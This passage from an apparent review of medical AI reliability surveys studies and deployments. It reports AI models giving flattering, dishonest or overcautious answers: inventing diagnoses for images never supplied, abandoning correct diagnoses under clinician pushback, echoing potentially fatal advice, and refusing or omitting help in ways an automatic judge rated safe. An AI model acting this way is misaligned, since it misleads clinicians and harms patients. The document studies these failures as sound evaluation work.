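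Tests on patients' messages gave more worrying results. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. They took 61 vignettes of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, and made nine changes that they considered clinically irrelevant, including typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, a hesitant or dramatic tone, and a different gender. They checked whether each model told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. The table shows the average effect across the nine changes, in percentage points above the variation from rerunning the original message.

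| | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 7.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Answers that changed towards less care | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Answers that wrongly changed towards less care | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 |

A dramatic tone had the largest effect, changing an additional 12.9% of answers about managing at home. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

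Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but the more harmful kind of error became more common, as it did with the ultrasound networks trained on noise. In simulated conversations between a patient and a model, accuracy fell by about 7% on average, and every type of change the researchers tried there lowered it.

Some of these changes may not be harmless. In one example, a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters asks when she would need a drug to prevent strokes. A widely used score for that decision has counted female sex as a risk factor, so changing her gender could reasonably change the answer. However, the researchers told MIT News that in follow-up work the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, which suggests most of the changes were harmless. The researchers also used the smaller Llama model both to rewrite some of the messages and to classify the answers,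 which may have introduced errors. All four models are now old, so the study cannot show whether current ones have the same weakness.

### Answering without the image

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested a material change to the input by removing the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions based on medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*. The text of the *JAMA* questions often gives enough information to find the answer, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can read medical images.

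The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer properly without the image. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | – | 3.4% |

Accuracy counts a refusal and a wrong diagnosis as the same failure, so it rewards guessing. Without the image, GPT-4o had by far the lowest accuracy, 3.4%, because it frequently refused to answer, which was the right response. GPT-5 got 66 of the 175 questions right without the image and 109 wrong. In a clinic, each of those 109 wrong answers could be a confident diagnosis of a scan that the model never received.

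To find out how the models beat chance, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When all four wrong options were irrelevant, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, so the model had apparently been getting clues from the familiar set of options, perhaps because it had seen the questions in training. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options are easy to rule out. Reordering the options, which shouldn't affect accuracy, lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points without the image and raised it by 4.6 points with it. On 175 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

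In another test, the researchers changed the correct answer to 40 questions by swapping the image for one that matched a different option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

These tests probably exaggerate how often a model would guess in a clinic. The prompt told the models to reply only with an option, which discouraged them from pointing out that the image was missing, and guessing is sensible in an exam. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answer with an option to abstain. On difficult *JAMA* cases with three wrong diagnoses, GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when the option read "None of the Above", but only 25% of the time when it read "I don't know" and 20% when it read "I need assistance". In the remaining cases it chose a wrong diagnosis. The wordings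 are not quite equivalent, because "None of the Above" was the correct answer, whereas "I don't know" is an admission of ignorance, but a doctor would prefer any of the three to a wrong diagnosis. Across the 17 models tested, larger ones were generally better at finding the right answer, but their ability to abstain did not improve as much.

### Newer models and missing images

Several models released after GPT-5 still had the problem, but to widely varying degrees. The news site The Decoder, reporting on *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), said that four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, reached 70–80% of their usual scores on six image and video benchmarks without any images. *MIRAGE* also found that a common instruction, telling models to base their statements on the visual evidence, made them describe nonexistent images more often.

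Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with no multiple-choice options to guess from. Each prompt asked for a diagnosis and stated that one image was attached, although none was, as could happen after a failed upload. The 36 scenarios paired 12 combinations of patient age, sex and race with a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole. Vohra ran each scenario 100 times. The response form let the model leave the diagnosis blank.

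The models had no images to examine, but GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses in all 36 scenarios. When asked about a 32-year-old Black man's X-ray, it named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 77 times out of 100. Claude invented diagnoses in only six scenarios, but in one of them, where a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma 94 times out of 100. When Vohra changed the words to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. Gemini rarely invented anything. The diagnoses tended to vary with the patients' demographics, and Vohra cannot tell whether this reflects bias or real differences in how common the diseases are.

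In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma responses, the explanation acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A doctor who read the explanation might notice the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis field into a record would omit that acknowledgment.

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that models hospitals can run on their own computers vary in similar ways. Without an X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined every question about whether a finding was present. Given a photograph of a cat, it often replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Mistral-Small-4 kept 86% of its correct answers without an X-ray because it nearly always answered no, which is correct whenever the finding is absent. A hospital that measured only accuracy on real X-rays would not discover this.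 *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a model's answer changes when the image is blank, scrambled, absent or replaced by a similar one.

Developers can reduce how often models answer from invalid images by training them to decline. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), this training cut the rate of such answers from 45–88%, depending on the model, to 3–18%. The trained models no longer answered from blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The models also declined to answer from some valid images.

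### When the clinician suggests an answer

A doctor who consults a model often has a diagnosis in mind. Mentioning it can help the model if the diagnosis is right and mislead it if the diagnosis is wrong. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested both situations in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published NEJM cases. They ran eight models, some at several settings for how much reasoning the model generates before it answers, making 21 configurations in total.

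Each configuration first received a case alone and listed possible diagnoses. It then received the case with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. The expert version included the correct diagnosis, and the misleading version left it out and recommended poor next steps. The researchers prompted the model to do its own analysis and not mimic the clinician. They ran every combination 20 times.

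With the expert list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, since the answer was on the list. With the misleading list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, ranging from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no meaningful change for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and less than half as much at its higher reasoning settings.

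The models also repeated poor next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these in at least one run, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, both at their highest reasoning settings. A doctor may find this hard to notice because the model presents the repeated advice as its own analysis, so it looks like a second opinion that agrees.

Lopez and colleagues tried simple remedies on three of the models. Adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident in the reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses lost to the misleading list, without reducing the benefit of the expert list. A doctor who is wrong but confident would not think to add such a sentence, but hospital software could add it to every request. The added sentence did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Another remedy was to run the model 20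 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, while keeping 73.1% of the helpful ones.

The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue against each model's diagnosis. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one.

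| Model | Gave in when the clinician was right | Gave in when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When a doctor disputes GPT-4o's answer, the model switches to the doctor's answer about as often when the doctor is wrong as when the doctor is right, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning switches about four times as often when the doctor is right, which makes its agreement better evidence, but it also rejects nearly three-quarters of correct challenges. Giving reasons did not always make the clinician more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis 43% of the time when the clinician explained the wrong one, and 74% of the time when the clinician only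 asserted it.

The newest models in this study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) adds some later evidence by pressing a vision-language model to change its answers to 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, with either the real image or a blank one. When falsely told that others agreed on a different answer, the model changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. Almost all the changes were for the worse. Challenging this model's answer therefore would not show a doctor whether it had used a scan. The model identified the image as blank on 35 of the 60 questions but abstained on only four to six of them.

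### Dangers that nobody asked about

A model can also fail when its information is complete but the question is too narrow, as people do. In a well-known experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to it. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) looked for the same effect in language models.

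Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency, such as a collapsed lung that was compressing the heart. The models received each description with one of three instructions: report all significant findings, provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, or report only the nodule. Shin then measured how often a model left out the emergency when given a narrower task, counting only cases in which it had reported the emergency when asked for everything. This separates omission from an inability to recognise the danger.

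When asked to report everything, the models reported the emergency almost every time. When asked for a work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When told to report only the nodule, none of the four mentioned the emergency, partly because they were following the instruction to leave out everything else. The work-up is a fairer test, because a doctor who asks for one would still expect to hear about a collapsed lung.

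In June 2026, Shin queried three more powerful models using 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83–96% of cases, even though one of the instructions told it not to, so the weakness was not universal. But Opus 4.8 was also the newest of the three, so the difference could come from its developer's training methods or from general progress. The evidence on GPT-5 is also limited because many of its responses were empty, leaving only nine usable pairs for the work-up instruction. Other language models scored the responses, and Shin, the sole author, spot-checked the scores.

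Shin gave GPT-4o mini's narrow reports and the original descriptions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to flag any critical finding that the reports had left out. It caught all 24 missing emergencies and raised three false alerts on another 24 descriptions with no emergency. The task was easier than it would be in a hospital because the descriptions stated every emergency in words, while a model checking a real scan would first have to detect a finding such as a collapsed lung in the image.

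## What a system should do with an input it cannot handle

A model will produce an answer for almost any input, including a blurred photograph or a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Developers can add four safeguards to stop unreliable answers, and an input normally passes through them in the following order.

| Safeguard | What it computes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality check | Whether the input is good enough to read | A clear photograph of the wrong patient |
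| Familiarity test | How closely the case resembles the training data | A familiar-looking patient whose findings now carry a different risk |
| Uncertainty estimate | How likely the answer is to be wrong | Mistakes that the model makes confidently |
| Abstention rule | Whether to answer or pass the case to a clinician | Whether the clinician will do any better |

### Quality checks and the Thai clinics

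A quality check is often a small, separate model that developers train on inputs people have graded as usable or unusable. It scores each new input, and the system rejects any that score below a threshold. A strict threshold prevents some errors but also rejects inputs that a person could have read.

Google learned how serious the consequences of this can be when clinics in Thailand used its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven of the clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Nurses had typically waited one to two weeks for an eye specialist to check photographs that the nurses thought looked normal, so getting an answer within minutes could be a real improvement.

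Google's system in Thailand rejected more than a fifth of the images. IDx-DR, by comparison, returned no result for about 4% of patients in its trial. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the developers had trained Google's system on high-resolution images, while the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light.

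Patients whose photographs failed the check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Beede and colleagues found that nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed the rejected photographs showed no disease, and some lost time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections added to the delays, as each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

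Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* reports that the team later had specialists review images the system rejected as unreadable, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient. A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, reports that 31.5% of 7,651 patients received a referral. That figure combines referrals for disease, unreadable images and poor eyesight, so it does not show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photograph.

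Poor images are a problem in richer countries too. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care settings were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics. Autonomous screening is most useful in primary care, where there is no eye specialist on site, but a quality check will also tend to reject the most patients there.

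### Why a model can be confident about an unfamiliar case

An invented model shows why a clear input can still produce a confident mistake. It predicts the risk that a patient will need dialysis from one blood result, creatinine, measured in the American unit (mg/dL):

LP = −4 + creatinine

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

The model predicts a risk of about 5% for a healthy patient with a creatinine of 1 mg/dL and 50% for a patient with a creatinine of 4 mg/dL. If a British hospital installs the model but forgets to convert its results from µmol/L to mg/dL, the healthy patient's creatinine is entered as 88, the linear predictor is 84, and the predicted risk is practically 100%.

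The model's confidence depends on how far a case is from the point where both answers are equally likely, not on how close it is to the training cases. An absurd value is very far from that point, so the model is very confident. Neural networks can fail in the same way. Many classifiers also produce probabilities that must add up to 100% across the diagnoses they were built to recognise, so if a patient has a disease that isn't on the list, the classifier divides the 100% among the wrong answers.

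A familiarity test measures the distance from the training cases directly. For a single measurement, it can count standard deviations from the average. If creatinine in the training data averaged 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, a value of 88 is more than 200 standard deviations away. For several measurements, developers can use the Mahalanobis distance, which also takes account of how the measurements vary together. For two measurements, the formula is:

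d² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Here, z₁ and z₂ are the distances of each measurement from its average, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose height and weight have r = 0.8 in the training data. A patient who is two standard deviations above average in both has a d of 2.1. A patient who is two above average in height and two below in weight has a d of 6.3, because that combination is much rarer. For images, developers often apply the formula to numbers that the network computes from the image, because individual pixels mean little on their own.

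These tests can flag differences that don't matter. Zech and colleagues' second network could identify which of two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A familiarity test that was equally sensitive to an image's source might flag every image from a new hospital, including those that the diagnostic model would read correctly. The tests can also miss changes that make the model's predictions wrong, because they examine only the inputs. If a new treatment halves the risk for patients with certain findings, those patients' inputs will look the same as before, but the model's predicted risks for them will be twice as high as they should be.

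### Estimating uncertainty

The simplest uncertainty estimate is the model's own predicted probability. A predicted risk near 50% indicates high uncertainty, and one near 0% or 100% indicates low uncertainty. As the creatinine example shows, this estimate can be badly wrong on unfamiliar cases.

Another method is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their answers. Such a group is called an ensemble. Here are five models' predictions for two invented patients:

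| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 48% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| Patient B | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 50% |

For Patient A, the models all rate the findings as ambiguous, so the doctor may need another test. For Patient B, the models' predictions differ, which suggests that the training data had too few similar patients to support a reliable prediction. The average alone would hide this difference. But an ensemble cannot detect a mistake that all its members make. Five versions of the creatinine model trained on American results would all predict that the healthy British patient was almost certain to need dialysis.

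Language models can also state how confident they are, but these statements are often uninformative. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* cites tests in which even accurate models expressed nearly the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, says he and his colleagues saw models make recommendations with the same confidence score for patients whose context was outside the models' training as for a textbook case.

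In an interview for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist in Belgium complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know".

### Deciding when to abstain

An abstention rule sets a limit on uncertainty. The system answers cases below the limit and passes the rest to a clinician. Two measures describe how well this works:

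coverage = cases the system answers / all cases

selective risk = cases the system answers wrongly / cases the system answers

Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. The hospital passes the 200 least certain cases to clinicians, and these include 50 of the model's errors.

| | Cases | Model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Passed to clinicians | 200 | 50 | 25% |
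| Answered by the system | 800 | 30 | 3.75% |

Coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3.75%. The uncertainty estimate is useful here, because declining to answer 200 cases chosen at random would have removed only about 16 errors and left the error rate at 8%.

But the 3.75% error rate covers only the cases the model answered. Clinicians still have to read the other 200, which are probably harder for people too. If they get 10% of those wrong, they add 20 errors, and patients face 50 errors in 1,000 cases, or 5%. If they get 25% wrong, the total is back to 80, and the hospital has paid for 200 readings without reducing it. The 30 errors among the answered cases are also ones where the model was more confident, and no clinician will review them if the system handles those cases autonomously.

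In *Beyond overconfidence*, Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) propose that a system should refer life-threatening or irreversible decisions to a person, even when the case looks straightforward.

### Learning when a clinician is more likely to be right

A rule based only on the model's uncertainty does not account for how well clinicians handle the same cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed a system called CoDoC to address this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC works with existing diagnostic AI products without changing them, because it needs only the score that the product gives each case. The researchers collected past cases for which they knew the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the correct answer. CoDoC uses these cases to learn at which scores a clinician's decision tends to be better than the AI's.

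Consider a score high enough for the AI to report disease. Passing the case to a clinician helps if the patient is healthy and the clinician clears them, but does harm if the patient has the disease and the clinician clears them. The calculation amounts to:

benefit of passing the case on = (1 − w) × H − w × D

H is the share of all healthy patients who have this score and whom clinicians clear. D is the same share for patients with the disease. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the hospital values detecting disease relative to avoiding false alarms. CoDoC passes the case to a clinician if the result is positive. If H is 4% and D is 1%, a weight of 0.5 gives +1.5%, so a clinician should decide. A weight of 0.9 gives −0.5%, so the AI's answer should stand. A matching formula covers scores at which the AI reports no disease.

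With few past cases, many cut-offs can look equally good by chance, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results on a small one.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC detected as many cancers as this process but called back fewer women, 41 per 1,000 instead of 48. It also cut readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

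For tuberculosis, Dvijotham and colleagues paired CoDoC with five commercial AI systems, using chest X-rays from Bangladesh. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems but did not improve the two most accurate, which gained almost nothing even when the researchers let CoDoC learn from the correct answers to the test cases. Involving a clinician does not automatically improve on a strong model, at least when the model's score determines which cases the clinician sees.

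All of these were simulations with past cases, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical. The radiologists read a normal mixture of cases, not just those that were difficult for an AI. They might perform differently if they knew the system had already removed the easy ones.

### Language models that ask questions

A language model can do more than abstain, because it can ask for missing information. An MIT-led team has proposed a way to encourage this, called BODHI, in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by Arslan, Benke and others. According to The Brighter Side of News, BODHI works through two rounds of prompting:

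1. The model classifies the task, estimates its uncertainty, identifies missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs.
2. It writes its reply to the clinician, following a rule based on its confidence and the complexity of the case. With high confidence and a simple case, it proceeds. With low confidence and a complex case, it recommends a human expert.

The team tested two small models, both now old, on 200 difficult cases from HealthBench Hard, a benchmark of health conversations.

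| | GPT-4.1-mini, before → after | GPT-4o-mini, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with appropriate clarifying questions | 7.8% → 97.3% | 0% → 73.5% |
| Overall quality score | 2.5% → 19.1% | 0% → 2.2% |

Scores for communication fell by about 12 percentage points for both models. The rise in questions is less impressive because the first prompt requires the model to write some every time. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* argues that a model should ask questions in nearly all of these cases. If so, the test cannot show whether BODHI would stop a model from asking when it already has enough information. Lange, who helped develop BODHI, acknowledges that it has not yet been tried in real clinical work. MIT News reports that the team is introducing it to clinicians in the Beth Israel Lahey Health system.

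Getting a model to ask questions may also be easier than stopping it from giving a wrong answer. When Guo and colleagues varied their instructions to the models, the models still tended not to abstain, and they doubt that better prompts alone can easily fix this.

Refusing to answer can also do harm. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) discusses a test of six models on 60 clinical scenarios. The help the models gave depended on whether the user appeared to be a professional, although the clinical facts were the same. A physician rated some replies as harmful because of what they left out, but a language model used as an automatic judge rated 73% of those replies as having no such harm. A developer who relied on such a judge could easily mistake an unhelpful refusal for a safe one.

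### Do the thresholds work at a new hospital?

An uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so distribution shift can make it wrong. The model for bleeding around the brain, which had a calibration-in-the-large of −1.40 in one group of patients, provides an example. Suppose a system built on it abstained whenever the predicted risk was between 30% and 70%. If the calibration slope were 1, that group would have had these results:

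| Predicted risk | Actual risk | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 20% | Abstains |
| 80% | About 50% | Reports a high risk |

The system would pass on patients whose risk was fairly low and give a confident answer for patients whose outcome was a coin toss.

Recent evidence on this question is mostly indirect. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) reports that decision-support models are often overconfident on outliers and shifted data, and that there is no adequate standard benchmark for testing clinical uncertainty estimates. It proposes a competition, CURED, that would rank models partly on the quality of these estimates. Better training may help. WashU's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn’t know* (2026) announces a training method called CURA, but a hospital would still need to check that its estimates held for local patients.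 The right alert threshold for Epic's sepsis model differed widely between health systems, which is another reason for caution.

In an older but more direct test, Dvijotham and colleagues used their mammography AI at an American screening centre that had not contributed training data, and the AI's accuracy fell. They then retrained CoDoC, but not the AI, on 8,783 local cases. The combination detected 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than the centre's radiologists alone, at a similar specificity and with 55% fewer readings. This supports retraining the abstention rule at each site, but it does not show that the original rule would have worked there.

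Dvijotham and colleagues also report that retraining on only 40 local cases was enough to improve on both the AI and the radiologists. That is surprising if they mean 40 ordinary screening cases, because only 139 of the 8,783 local cases were cancers, so a random 40 would usually include one or none.

A hospital can monitor coverage without knowing any diagnoses by counting how often the system abstains during a silent trial. A high rate of rejected images would have given the Thai clinics an early warning. Measuring selective risk is harder, because someone has to find the correct answers for cases that the system handled alone. Small audits also give imprecise estimates. If reviewers checked 100 of the 800 answered cases in the earlier example and found four errors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 10%, so the hospital could not tell whether the error rate among answered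 cases was lower than the model's original 8%.

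## Whether clinicians catch the system's errors

Even with a good abstention rule, a system gives some wrong answers. The argument for assistive design depends on how often clinicians notice these errors.

### How the experiments work

To test whether clinicians catch an AI system's errors, researchers usually use past cases with known answers. They show clinicians each case with an AI output that is sometimes wrong, either because the researchers planted an error or because a real system made one. They then compare the clinicians' decisions with their unaided decisions, or with their decisions after correct outputs. The choice of comparison affects how harmful wrong outputs appear. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right unaided, 90% with a correct output and 50% with a wrong one. The wrong output lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points, but researchers who didn't measure unaided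 decisions would see only the 40-point gap between correct and wrong outputs.

A wrong output can lead a clinician to accept a false finding, such as a cancer in a healthy breast (an error of commission), or to overlook a real one that the system did not flag (an error of omission). Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because there is no alert for the clinician to check.

Clinicians can also reject correct outputs, a tendency that five radiology societies call algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. A harmful override occurs when a clinician replaces a correct AI output with a wrong decision.

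Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, counted both kinds of mistake. They gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. Each physician first answered a question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physician could then keep or change the first answer.

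| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician's final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right (error caught) | 31 of 48 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 of 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 of 171 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (harmful override) | 61 of 171 |

When physicians were initially right and CORA contradicted them, they kept their answer 65% of the time. But the counts imply that the physician and CORA were both initially wrong in 44 decisions, and the physician didn't reach the right answer in any of them. Across all 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physicians ended up right only about a third of the time. They still did better with CORA than without it, because CORA was right in most cases.

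### Accepting a wrong output

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that they believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

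| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists read no mammograms unaided, so the gap between the columns includes any help from the correct suggestions. The scale has several grades, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer.

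*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) did test clinicians without AI as a comparison. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

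Unaided, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some of these maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points among the clinicians who saw them. The difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could easily be due to chance.

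This experiment is relevant to shortcut learning because the biased models used the same kind of clue as the pneumonia network that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from. The clinicians mostly failed to keep the bias from affecting their decisions. But with only three biased predictions, they had little chance to spot a pattern, and someone who used such a model for months might become suspicious.

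Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested written advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

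Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for physicians with sound advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without access to AI, so it cannot show how much worse the flawed advice was than no advice. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

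Models newer than GPT-4o also make mistakes that doctors need to catch. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. The trial compared physicians who received warning cues with physicians who did not, so it measured the effect of the cues rather than the effect of the errors.

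### Missing what the system does not flag

A University of Nottingham pilot study published in July 2026 measured errors of omission. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers first interpreted mammograms unaided. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool, which marked and scored suspicious regions. The 60 cases in the analysis included 14 cancers that the tool had missed.

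The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. They could find many of these cancers on their own, so difficulty alone does not explain why they missed them with the tool.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three regions, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall that woman when reading without the tool, but only two did after seeing the marks. Specificity may have risen because the readers took low scores as reassurance. If so, some marks that the analysis counts as false alarms were useful to them.

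The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the tool had missed, the readers fixed their gaze slightly less often than before (0.44 times per second, down from 0.47) and for slightly less time. This fits an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention (summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). But such small changes seem unlikely to account for such a large drop in detection, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

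The size of the drop is uncertain because the study included only ten readers and 14 missed cancers. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so differences between the rounds other than the tool could have contributed to the drop.

### What makes an error easier to catch

Experience helped readers catch the system's errors in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and it seems to help with brain scans too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel). When an AI system falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced ones, but stayed at 63.3% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

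Experience is a poor guide to which clinicians benefit from AI overall. Among 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI, neither years of practice, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted who would improve. Average error fell by about 0.5 points on a 100-point probability scale among the half who gained most, and rose by about 0.4 among the other half. The radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict improvement either. Skill and improvement appeared linked when researchers measured both on the same cases, because someone who does badly on a case by bad luck tends to do better on a second attempt, with or without AI. The link largely disappeared when the researchers used separate cases. These results combine correct and incorrect AI outputs, so they don't contradict the evidence that experience helps people to resist errors.

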